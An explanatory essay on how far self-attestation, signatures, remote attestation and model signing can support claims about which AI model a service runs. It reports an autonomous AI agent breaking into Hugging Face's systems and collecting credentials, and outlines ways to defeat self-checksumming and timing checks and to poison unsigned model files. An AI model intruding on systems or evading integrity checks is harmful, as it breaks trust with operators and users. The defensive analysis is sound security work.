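# The Limits of Self-Attestation in AI Provenance and Integrity Claims

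## Integrity claims and how to weigh them

An integrity claim is a statement about what a computer system consists of or where something in it came from, such as which program is running, which files it loaded, who built them, or which model wrote an answer. In AI, these statements mostly come from interested parties. Companies state which models they run and what went into the models they trained, and some systems report on their own contents. These are all examples of self-attestation, a claim about a system's integrity made by the system itself or by whoever builds or runs it. Engineers have devised many checks to back up such claims, from published file fingerprints to processors that sign a record of the software they load. Anyone who relies on one of these checks still has to trust somebody. How strongly a passed check supports a claim depends on how much more likely the check is to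 pass if the claim is true than if it is false.

### What a supplier claims

A company might sell access to a language model over the internet and state on its website that it serves a specific open-weight model, unmodified. "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The customer sees only the text they send to the company's servers and the text they get back.

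That one sentence on the website combines several claims. The first is that the weights on the servers are the files the developer released, which depends on the developer's own earlier claim that those files are its release. The second is that the serving software loads those weights and runs requests through them without adding hidden instructions or cutting anything off. The third is that the answer on the customer's screen came from that software running those weights on that request. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a supplier could keep a perfect copy of the weights on disk but send half its traffic to a cheaper model.

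*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving what a model service computed, lists ways a supplier may depart from the service it names: using a smaller model at busy times, rounding weights to fewer bits (quantization), shortening the context, substituting a cheaper hidden prompt, or reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Each saves the supplier money, and none shows in the text if the supplier does it only occasionally. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, cite a mid-2024 audit that compared nine commercial providers' Llama models with the weights Meta had released. Of 31 endpoints (the network addresses where a service answers), 11 gave answers with a different statistical distribution from the reference. The audit did not measure why they differed, and a bug or a changed setting could produce a difference as easily as a decision to cut costs.

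"Unmodified" also needs a definition, because two honest servers running the same weights can differ slightly in their arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues give one under the name "service integrity". For every request *x* in an agreed workload, they require

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) is the distribution of complete outputs from the service, M\*(x) is the distribution from the model the customer contracted for, D is an agreed measure of distance between them, and ε is an allowance for harmless differences due to hardware and to the grouping of requests. They add a condition on billing: the charge must equal the published price for the tokens (chunks of text) that the service actually used. A supplier that has never agreed on a D and an ε with anyone has made a claim that is very hard to fail.

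Who makes a claim matters as much as its content. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* asks four questions: what the claim is, who makes it, who believes it and acts on it, and who can check it. Here the customer believes the claim and acts on it but cannot check it. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth*, documentation for an open-source logging system, identifies that gap as the danger and lists reasons a claimant might state something false: software bugs, human error, greed, a single disloyal employee, outside coercion, and stolen keys. Several of these can affect an honest company. A well-meaning supplier with an intruder on its network can publish false claims for months without knowing it, so a supplier's good character is weaker evidence for its claims than it seems.

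### Digests, signatures and what they rest on

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. Two people can therefore check whether their copies of a very large file are the same by comparing digests. A match shows only that the file is identical to the one used to compute the expected digest. If an intruder replaces both the weights on a download page and the digest printed beside them, the digests will still match.

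A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a related public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that a recipient can show the signature to a third party, so the signer cannot easily disown it.

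A model is usually many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file with its digest and puts one signature over the whole list. The recipient recomputes each digest from the copy on disk and compares it with the list. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog this way since March 2025. Successful verification confirms that somebody with the private key signed those files and that the files have not changed since. Maruseac and colleagues write that it confirms a model as "untampered and authentic", which is slightly too strong because a thief with the key could produce signatures that also verify.

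A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that the key belongs to a given website or company. The certificate is therefore itself a claim by the authority, and browsers accept it because the browser's maker put that authority on a built-in list. Anyone can produce a valid signature with their own key, so it matters who signed as well as whether the signature is valid. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its own weights tell users to confirm that a particular IBM identity did the signing.

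Suppose a thief steals a phone maker's signing key and sends a malicious update to one person. The phone accepts it, and nobody else ever sees it. transparency.dev uses this case to motivate the transparency log, a public record of signed statements that can only be added to, with cryptographic proofs that let anyone detect a later removal or alteration. If phones refuse any update that is missing from the log, the thief has to publish the attack in order to carry it out. In the log described by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, the operator checks the signature on a statement, adds the statement to the record and returns a receipt, which anyone can later verify without contacting the log. Everyone must see the same sequence of entries, because otherwise the operator could hide an attack by showing one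 history to the victim and another to the public. According to the document, dishonest or compromised signers can still add false statements, but the log makes them accountable afterwards. Someone also has to inspect the software listed in the log, which the log does not guarantee, as the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026).

For a running machine, the equivalent of these file checks is a measurement, a digest of code and settings that the machine records as it loads them. A program that measured itself could report any digest, so in the usual design each layer measures the next before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures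 the first component in the chain, which is called a root of trust. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian glossary, includes an international standards definition that says this component must behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". A person or company can also fill this role, as whoever guards the private key does in a signature check.

With these terms the supplier's sentence can go into a table.

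| Claim | Who makes it | With what key | Who could make it falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| These files are the released model | The developer | The developer's signing key, if it signs releases | Anyone who holds that key or can get something signed with it |
| The servers loaded these files | The supplier | Usually none; a key inside the chip if the servers have protected processors | The supplier; with protected hardware, whoever can misuse the chip's key |
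| The serving software does nothing else | The supplier | As for the loaded files | The supplier, or whoever wrote or built the software |
| This answer came from those weights | The supplier | The website's certificate, which covers the connection and not the computation | The supplier, or a reseller in between |

Only the developer's claim commonly comes with a key that helps verify it, and that claim is the least in doubt. Customers cannot fill in the other rows by themselves. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences for model services and found that every cryptographic or hardware mechanism against a misbehaving provider needs that provider's cooperation.

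### Who does what in remote attestation

Remote attestation is a procedure by which one machine gives another believable information about its own state. The architecture document by Birkholz and colleagues, better known by its number, RFC 9334, gives the vocabulary that most of the field now uses. (The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as an informational document, which is a lesser thing than an internet standard.)

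Suppose the supplier's server has a protected processor that can sign measurements. The server is then the *attester*, which produces evidence, a set of claims about itself. A *verifier* checks that evidence against a policy and issues a result. The *relying party*, here the customer, uses the result to decide whether to send confidential text. The verifier needs two things that the server cannot sensibly supply about itself. An *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, provides assurance that the chip measures and signs properly. A *reference value provider* supplies reference values, the measurements to expect if the right software is running, so that the verifier has something to compare the server's measurements with.

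RFC 9334 permits one organisation to hold several roles at once. If the supplier writes the serving software, publishes the reference values for it, runs the verifier and shows the customer a green tick, then every role is filled but the customer is still taking the supplier's word. The chip's manufacturer may be the only independent party. The Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, which can remove even that separation.

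Evidence can also be out of date. A verifier can send the attester an unpredictable number to sign along with its claims, and a correct reply shows that the attester signed after the number was sent. It doesn't show when the machine took the measurements, which may have been at start-up, long before.

The word "attestation" has a second, unrelated use. The supply-chain document by Birkholz and colleagues reproduces two official definitions: a signature over measurements stored in hardware, and any formal statement that something meets specified requirements. A supplier who offers "an attestation" may mean a chip's signature or a letter from the compliance department, so it is worth asking which.

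### How much a pass is worth

The effect of a check on a reader's confidence follows from Bayes' rule, which takes its simplest form in odds:

**posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if the claim is false)**

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before the check, and the posterior odds are the odds after the claim passes it. The fraction on the right is the evidential weight.

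Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 2% chance of being compromised. The prior odds that it is sound are then 98 to 2, or 49:1. Assume also that a sound system always passes.

| Share of compromised systems that pass | Evidential weight | Odds after a pass | Remaining chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 49:1 | 2% |
| Half | 2 | 98:1 | about 1% |
| 5% | 20 | 980:1 | about 0.1% |

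If every compromised system passes a check, passing it is no evidence of integrity, however much mathematics the check involves. To weigh a passing result, a reader needs to know how often compromised systems pass, but hardly anyone can measure this rate because compromises that pass every check tend to go uncounted. In practice, evaluators estimate it by argument, listing the ways the claim could be false and asking whether the check would still pass in each case.

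The middle row of the table could describe a case where half of all compromises involve a stolen signing key and the other half involve tampering with files on a download site. A signature check passes in all the key thefts and in none of the tampering, so it passes in half of all compromises and has a weight of 2. After a pass, the remaining 1% chance of compromise is entirely key theft. Repeating the signature check adds nothing, and a further check helps only if it can fail when the signing key has been stolen.

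The same rule applies to failures, using the chances of failing instead of passing. A failure can be weak evidence when a check is unreliable. If 10% of sound systems fail by accident and 95% of compromised ones fail, a failure lowers the odds that a system is sound from 49:1 to about 5:1, so the system is still probably sound. This is a practical concern for operators because, according to the Trusted Computing Group, one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned.

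Prior odds vary widely between claims. For "this endpoint serves the model as released", the 2024 audit offers a crude starting point. It found no detectable difference at 20 endpoints and a difference at 11, which gives odds of about 1.8:1. A check of weight 20 raises those odds to about 36:1, far below the 980:1 that results from assuming a 2% chance that the claim is false. The audit is old and covered one family of models, so its figure should be treated cautiously, but it does suggest that 2% would be too low for some suppliers.

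### Authentic, unchanged and fit for use

A check's weight depends on which claim it is meant to support. *Authenticity* concerns who issued something. *Integrity*, in the narrow sense, means that it has not changed since it was issued. *Fitness* means that it is safe, or does what its maker says it does. Most checks provide evidence only about authenticity and integrity.

An integrity claim covers only changes made after a particular moment. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes signing a model at the end of training from signing it at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. If the model was signed at publication, the altered version would still pass verification.

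Fitness is harder to establish. Suppose the worry is that a developer's model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The developer signs the release whether or not the backdoor is there, so the signature verifies either way. It therefore has a weight of 1 for this claim and leaves the odds at 49:1, even though it may be excellent evidence that nobody swapped the files in transit. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* separates these kinds of claim using the example of a phone update, which is claimed to have a certain digest, to be the only update with its version number, and to work correctly with no known avenues of attack. The manufacturer's security team can check the first two claims against a log. For the third, in the example, a security company analyses the update for malware.

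CoSAI allows for signed claims that a model "has property P", such as a score on a benchmark, as well as claims about digests and about how the model was made. Each claim ends with the name of the identity that attests to it. Signing a score ties it to that identity and prevents later editing, but the score's accuracy still depends on the signer. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is for consumers to trust the signer less in future, which requires somebody to discover that the claim was false. Similarly, the Trusted Computing Group says that a software digest becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. It suggests either a single vetted audit that all of a vendor's customers can rely on or publication of the software for anyone to inspect. The digest is still needed, but only to show that the copy on the server is the copy the auditors read.

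## Asking a program to check itself

Checking whether a server runs the software that its auditors read requires computing a digest on the server, and the easiest way is to have the software already running there compute it. Programmers have built such self-checks since at least the 1990s, at first mainly to stop people from removing copy protection.

### Hashing its own file

In the simplest self-check, a program computes a hash of its own file on disk or of the part of memory that holds its instructions. It then either compares the hash with a stored value and does not start if they differ, or sends the hash to someone who knows the expected value.

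Whoever modifies the program can also modify these steps. They can delete the comparison, replace the stored digest with that of the altered file, or have the program send the expected digest as a fixed string without reading anything. A developer who wants outsiders to check the program has to publish the expected digest, so it isn't secret. If the person tampering knows about the check, the altered program can pass as reliably as the genuine one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence that the program is genuine.

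Self-hashing does catch accidents. A disk error or a broken download changes the file, and a damaged file has practically no chance of matching a 256-bit digest. It also catches tampering by people who didn't know the check was there, such as the author of a virus that attaches itself to every program it finds. A supplier with hundreds of servers can sensibly use it to find the one that loaded last month's weights. A customer who doubts the supplier learns nothing from the same check. (A language model that states its own name offers even less, since it computes no digest at all.)

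A common improvement is for the verifier to send an unpredictable number, called a challenge, and ask for H(challenge || file), where H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The server can no longer replay an old answer, but it can still keep an untouched copy of the file beside the altered one and calculate the new answer from that copy. The supplier imagined earlier, which kept a perfect copy of the weights on disk and sent half its traffic to a cheaper model, would pass every time. A correct answer shows that somebody had access to the whole file after the verifier sent the challenge. That is useful for checking that a backup still exists, but it doesn't show which file the server uses to answer customers.

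### Checksums hidden throughout a program

One response was to make the check hard to find and remove. *Self-checksumming* code contains many small routines that compute checksums of the program's own instructions. A checksum is a short value similar to a digest, but often simpler and quicker to calculate. The 2005 conference talk *Strengthening Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* lists three well-known designs, one from 1996 and two from 2001.

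*A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes how a program can use checksums to check itself. The program may contain hundreds of checksum routines with overlapping ranges, so that most routines are checked by others. It also uses the results in its ordinary calculations, so a wrong checksum might cause a failure only much later, which makes the responsible routine hard to trace. Anyone who wants to change a single instruction has to disable nearly all the routines at once.

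Wurster and colleagues defeated this design without looking for the routines. Every scheme of this type, they noticed, assumes that

D(x) = I(x)

where D(x) is what a program gets when it reads memory address x as data, and I(x) is what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from the same address. Many processors handle the two kinds of access separately, and the operating system has some control over where each one leads. An operating system in hostile hands can therefore send the program's reads to a clean copy of its code while the processor runs an altered copy. All the checksums come out right because the routines really are reading the original code.

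They built this attack for the UltraSparc processor and used it to change the behaviour of a self-checksumming program without setting off its checks. The altered program ran at almost full speed. One tool would work against all programs of this kind, because the method did not depend on how a particular program hid its routines. Their x86 version relied on a different processor feature, and neither version was practical on PowerPC, AMD64 or ARM chips. *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005) extended the result to those chips.

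Wurster and colleagues defend giving the attacker control of the operating system as the standard assumption in this field, where the program runs on a machine that belongs to the person under suspicion. The assumption holds for a company serving a model from its own computers. Hidden checksums still have some value against an intruder who can change a program's file but doesn't control the operating system.

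The 2005 talk proposed a defence in which the program rewrites one of its own instructions and then runs it. If reads and instruction fetches go to different copies of the program, the change affects only one copy and the processor runs the old instruction from the other, which exposes the split. An emulator, a program that imitates a whole processor, is harder to detect this way because it handles every access itself. But it runs much more slowly than a real processor, which a verifier with a clock could notice.

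### Timing the answer

*Software-based attestation* treats a slow answer as evidence of tampering. The verifier sends a challenge, the device computes a checksum over its own checking code, and the verifier accepts the answer only if it is correct and on time. The designers write the calculation so that every known way of faking it takes extra steps, and they have the device repeat it until those steps add up to a measurable delay.

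Genuinity, an early attempt, relied on side effects of a particular machine's calculations that an impostor supposedly could not simulate quickly. Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) broke it in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software* and argued that such schemes were unlikely to succeed without trusted hardware.

SWATT, a scheme from the same period for small embedded devices, reads memory in an unpredictable order set by the challenge. An attacker who has altered part of the memory can save the original contents elsewhere and redirect reads to them. But the attacker can't predict which reads will land on the altered part, so their code has to test every address, which takes extra time. There must also be enough random reads to cover the whole memory. For a memory of *n* words, the chance that *c* × *n* × ln *n* reads miss at least one word is at most *n*^(1−*c*). With 1,000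 words and *c* = 2, about 13,800 reads leave at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that some word went unread.

Seshadri, Luk and colleagues applied the idea to an ordinary PC in *Pioneer* (2005). Their checksum also includes the code's location in memory and the state of the processor, so an attacker who runs altered code while reading a clean copy elsewhere in memory has to fake those values too. Once the checking code has passed, it hashes the target program, sends the digest to the verifier and starts the program.

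They worked out how long the check has to run from

n > c × a / o

where *n* is the number of repetitions, *c* is now the processor's clock speed, *a* is the most time that a cheat could save elsewhere, and *o* is the number of extra processor cycles that cheating costs per repetition. On their 2.8 GHz machine, a cheat might save up to 0.2516 milliseconds, nearly all of it by avoiding network delay. The cheapest attack they identified cost 0.6 cycles per repetition. The formula gives about 1.2 million repetitions. They rounded this up to 1.25 million and then doubled it to allow for variations in the network.

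An honest run of 2.5 million repetitions took about 49 milliseconds. On these figures, cheating adds about 0.54 milliseconds, or roughly 1%, and the check depends on detecting that difference. Seshadri and colleagues tested it for two hours at each of two places on their local network. Every two minutes, the verifier sent one challenge to the honest code and one to the cheating code. It detected the cheating code every time. At one location it also rejected the honest code in 5 of 60 trials, because the network was sometimes slower than the designers had allowed for.

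These results make a pass strong evidence against the tested attack, which added two instructions to the honest code. They provide little evidence about attacks with less overhead that the team had not thought of, so the verifier has to rely on several assumptions to rule those out.

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows the exact processor, clock speed and memory delay | Running the processor slightly over 1% faster would hide the cheat's delay |
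| Nobody can write a faster version of the checksum | An attacker could spend the time saved on cheating |
| The machine cannot contact a helper during the check | A faster computer could work out the correct answer from a clean copy |
| Network delay is short and predictable | The verifier cannot tell a slow calculation from a slow connection |

The assumption that no faster code exists is the hardest to check. Seshadri and colleagues say that proving their code is the fastest possible is an open problem. They arranged the instructions by trial and error because the processor's maker had not published the details they needed. They found places where an extra instruction took no additional time, which an attacker could use.

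Distance is also a problem. If network delay were uncertain by 25 milliseconds, which is not unusual over the internet, the same formula would require a check lasting about 2.3 seconds before any safety margin, and the machine could do nothing else during that time. Seshadri and colleagues had in mind networks under a single administrator, who can stop a machine from contacting anything except the verifier while the check runs. A customer of an online model service cannot impose that restriction on the supplier's data centre, which also contains many fast computers that could act as helpers.

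Even on a suitable network, Pioneer had gaps. Its designers acknowledge that their implementation does not defend against attacks that separate memory reads from instruction fetches, and they sketch two possible remedies. *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post, argued that VMware's virtual machine monitor, software that runs an entire operating system inside a simulated computer, already proved the scheme vulnerable. According to the post, the designers had ruled this out based on unfounded assumptions about how such monitors work. Seshadri and colleagues also used Pioneer to look for rootkits, malicious software that hides inside an operating system, and noted that a malicious operating system could remove itself when a challenge arrived. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the system was clean beforehand.

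*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known criticism of the approach. It presents two general attacks, both carried out on commercially available sensors. One is a rootkit that runs fragments of the device's legitimate code, so it needs little code of its own in the memory being checked. The other compresses the legitimate program to make room for malicious code, then decompresses the program as the check reads it, which undermines schemes that rely on leaving no free memory. In a talk with the same title, Francillon, a member of the team, also described specific attacks on SWATT and a related family of schemes called ICE, and argued that they would be difficult to fix.

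Two of Pioneer's designers, Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, published a rebuttal the following year, but the critics were not persuaded. In 2012, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, who included two of the 2009 critics, wrote that software-only methods "lack concrete security guarantees" and turned to inexpensive hardware support instead. Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013) complained that designers had discussed their goals and assumptions only vaguely, which limited confidence in their claims. This seems fair even if some of the individual attacks can be answered. A timed checksum can be good evidence about one well-understood machine connected by a short cable, but nobody has shown that it is good evidence about a distant server under someone else's control.

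### Measuring each stage before it runs

In all these schemes, the code being checked calculates its own checksum. In measured start-up, each stage instead measures the next, as in the earlier bootloader example, and sends the result to a separate chip before handing over control. On PCs and servers, this chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

The chip keeps the result in a register, a small piece of memory that software cannot simply overwrite. When the machine powers on, the register in this example holds zeros. After that, software can only *extend* it:

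new = H(old || measurement)

The chip joins the new measurement to the register's current value, hashes the two together and stores the result. Suppose a model server starts in three stages, with the following register values:

- At power-on, R₀ is all zeros.
- Fixed start-up code measures the bootloader as m₁, and the register becomes R₁ = H(R₀ || m₁).
- The bootloader measures the operating system's kernel as m₂, and the register becomes R₂ = H(R₁ || m₂).
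- The kernel measures the model-serving program as m₃, and the register becomes R₃ = H(R₂ || m₃).

The chip can sign the register's contents to show where they came from. A verifier who knows the three correct measurements can calculate R₃ and compare it with the chip's value. The machine normally also keeps a list of the measurements. This list needs no special protection, because the verifier can repeat the calculation from it, and a false entry will produce a final value that doesn't match the chip's.

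If an intruder has replaced the kernel, the genuine bootloader measures the replacement before running it and gets a different digest, m₂′. The register then holds H(R₁ || m₂′). The altered kernel can then send the chip any value, including the genuine m₂ and m₃, but the chip only hashes each new value together with the wrong one already in the register. To reach R₃, the intruder would need a measurement that turns the wrong value into the right one, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for a sound hash function. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also runs the fixed start-up code again, and the bootloader measures the altered kernel as before.

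This closes the loophole in self-hashing, but only for what the machine loads at start-up. If an intruder later changes the kernel in memory, R₃ stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer Pioneer, which can check a machine while it runs. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes the same weakness in DICE, a start-up measurement scheme for devices whose processors are too limited for a TPM. "TOCTOU" stands for "time of check to time of use", the gap between checking something and using it, during which it can change.

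The root of trust here is the first stage, the manufacturer's fixed start-up code. If that code is malicious, it can send the chip the correct m₁ but start a different bootloader, which can then supply the correct m₂ and m₃, so the register still ends at R₃. The verifier also has to trust the chip to store and report the measurements. *Turtles All The Way Down* (McCune, Perrig and colleagues, 2007) introduces the problem of what trust finally rests on with the old joke that the world rests on a tortoise, which stands on an endless stack of other tortoises.

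Manufacturers can protect that code by putting it where software cannot change it, but this also makes mistakes difficult to correct. In 2005, Seshadri and colleagues pointed out that researchers had found a way to break SHA-1, the hash function then used in measured start-up. An attacker could prepare a harmless program and a malicious one with the same digest, then replace the first with the second without changing the register. Because the measuring code was built into the hardware, owners of existing machines could not correct it with a software update and would have had to replace the hardware.

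## Checking a signature on model weights

Someone who downloads a model, unlike the customer of a remote service, can hash the files with their own software on their own machine, so the supplier can't fake the calculation. They still need to know the expected digests. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running language models locally, points out that the comparison is only as secure as the way the user got the expected digest. A signature makes this easier because the recipient can start from knowing who should have published the model and doesn't need a trusted digest for every file.

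### One signature for many files

A large model comes as a set of files that can total more than 100 GB. In the OMS format, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a publisher lists each file's path and digest in a *manifest* and signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher can sign a model without repackaging it.

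Suppose a model has three files and an intruder has altered the chat template, which specifies how the software formats a user's messages before passing them to the model. The digests here are invented and shortened.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Match |
| tokenizer.json | b052… | b052… | Match |
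| chat_template.jinja | 3fa9… | e814… | Mismatch |

The standard tool for the format, documented in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), verifies the signature on the manifest and then hashes the files on disk. In this case the signature is valid because the intruder didn't change the manifest, but the template's digest doesn't match the one recorded there, so the tool rejects the model.

The intruder could also edit the manifest to list e814… for the template. All three digests would then match, but the signature would fail because it covers the old list. If the intruder signs the edited manifest with a new key, the signature will be valid too. Only the signer's identity will be wrong, and a recipient who doesn't check it will accept the altered model.

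If the developer had signed only the weights, the altered template would have passed without any of this effort. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other files the signature doesn't cover. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do this because they expect people to want to edit templates and settings.

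The format lets the publisher choose the key. Maruseac and colleagues list four options, and each requires the recipient to have something different in advance.

| Signing method | What the recipient needs in advance | Who links the key to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The developer's public key | Whoever gave the recipient the key |
| Self-signed certificate | The developer's certificate | The developer alone |
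| Company certificate authority | The authority's root certificate | The company that runs the authority |
| Sigstore | The expected account and login provider | The login provider and Sigstore |

A self-signed certificate attaches a name to a key, but the owner of the key chose the name. The certificate is no better than a bare key unless the recipient got it from a trustworthy source.

### Signing without a long-lived key

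A developer who signs with an ordinary key has to guard it for years, and a thief who copies it can sign models until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free set of signing tools and services, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Its developers call this "keyless" signing, although it does use a key for a few moments. Sigstore describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The signer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider issues an identity token, a signed statement that this person controls the account.
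2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys.
3. The tool sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate linking that key to that account and publishes the certificate in a public log. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
4. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. The tool records the signature, the certificate and the digest of what it signed in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.

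The certificate expires before anyone downloads the model. The Rekor entry has a timestamp, so a recipient can confirm that the signer made the signature during the 10 minutes when the certificate was valid.

Attackers no longer have a signing key worth stealing, but they can target the developer's account instead. Anyone who takes it over can get a genuine certificate in the developer's name, as could an intruder at the login provider or at Fulcio. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges both possibilities but says a fraudulent certificate is useless unless it appears in the public log, where somebody can spot it. It adds that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might go undetected if no outsiders monitor the logs.

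The developer is best placed to watch for signatures in their own name, since nobody else knows which ones they made. The tools for this are recent. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025) reported that the security company was still preparing Rekor's monitoring program for production use.

### The check, in order

For someone about to use a downloaded model, the full check has six steps.

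1. **Find out who should have signed the model, or what its digests should be, from somewhere other than the download page.** Otherwise an intruder who replaces the files can replace the expected digests or the name of the signer as well.
2. **Hash every file.** Without this step, a perfectly valid signature may belong to a manifest that doesn't describe the files on disk.
3. **Verify the signature on the manifest.** If the recipient skips this, an intruder can simply edit the list.
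4. **Compare the signer with the expected one.** Anybody can sign a model, so without this comparison an impostor's signature passes.
5. **Check the log entry, if the signer used Sigstore.** Without it, the recipient can't tell whether the signer used the certificate before it expired, and a thief could show a forged release to one victim without leaving a public trace.
6. **Record the digests and fetch exactly that version from then on.** A name or a version label can lead to different files next week.

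Sigstore's tool handles most of this in one command, but it cannot determine who should have signed the model. It has default settings for signing but none for verification, so a user verifying a keyless signature has to supply both the signer's account and the login provider that authenticated it. The provider matters because an email address in a certificate is only as reliable as the service that checked it. For its Granite models, IBM gives the address of a "Granite preview" account and names a login service on IBM's own domain.

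*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of software registries, describes three ways to form an expectation about a release. They come from SLSA, a specification for grading how well software makers protect their source code and builds. A recipient can trust whoever signed the first version they saw and object if the signer later changes. The producer can announce what to expect, as IBM does, or the expectation can be stored in the project's source code. Trusting the first signer is easiest, but it doesn't protect someone whose first download came from an impostor.

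A break-in at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, shows why the expected digests should come from somewhere other than the site hosting the weights. In July 2026, the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems and collected internal credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed that its own models were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. If the intruder had altered those models and the digests on the same pages, the two would still have matched, and users would have had no warning.

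Signatures can have this problem too. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to use NVIDIA's own catalog service to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking the signature. Anyone who controlled that service could replace all three. A user who saved the certificate months earlier, or who compares it with a copy obtained elsewhere, is much better protected.

### Lookalikes, reused names and moving labels

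In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter became the top trending item on Hugging Face. The attackers behind it imitated a genuine OpenAI release, copying its description almost word for word, and told users to run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. HiddenLayer counted about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and judged that the attackers had almost certainly inflated both (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

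The attackers did not have to break a signature or steal an account. If they had signed their files, the signature would have been valid, and only a user who compared the signer with OpenAI's real identity would have noticed the impersonation. One function in the script had a name suggesting that it verified a checksum, but it fetched commands from the attackers. This is a good reason not to rely on a checking program that comes with the files it checks.

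A correct name can also mislead. Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's name and its own. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports that, at the time, anyone could register a publisher name after its owner had deleted it. The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered models under abandoned names. For each platform, they took over one such name and uploaded their own model under the old title, and the platform ran their code when they deployed it. Their access on Google's platform was limited to one isolated container, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared.

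Ownership transfers are harder to notice. If a company moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers it, the redirect stops and the same programs start fetching the stranger's model.

Pinning a download to a specific commit, a fixed snapshot of the repository, keeps the files from changing between downloads. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* repeats the usual advice to pin each download and keep a copy in storage that the user controls. A publisher can point a label such as "latest" at new files at any time. NVIDIA's verification instructions use such a label in their example, so someone who follows them twice, a month apart, might verify two different models,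 both with valid signatures. If a safety team tested the first, its results may not apply to the second. However, a pinned copy doesn't receive corrections, and somebody has to repeat the check before each update.

### Who signs their models

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025, so model signing is a young practice. NVIDIA is the largest adopter with public documentation. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company signs everything it publishes in its catalog, but an NVIDIA white paper on its security practices says only that signing has started and that complete coverage is the eventual goal.

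NVIDIA's catalog includes models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published this copy. To believe the weights are the ones Meta released, the user has to trust NVIDIA's handling of them or find a statement from Meta to check them against.

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Google tried having Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, sign each upload automatically using the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated signing, but describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. This design would spare developers nearly all the effort, but it would also make the site responsible for the identity of every signer, so an attacker who broke into the site could produce valid signatures in anyone's name.

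There seems to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face, which hosts far more models than these companies do. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that the site let publishers sign individual changes to their repositories but had no stated policy on signing. Hugging Face held more than 590,000 models at the time, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) later collected records for over 1.9 million. Even without a count, it is safe to assume that a model picked at random there has no signature covering all its files.

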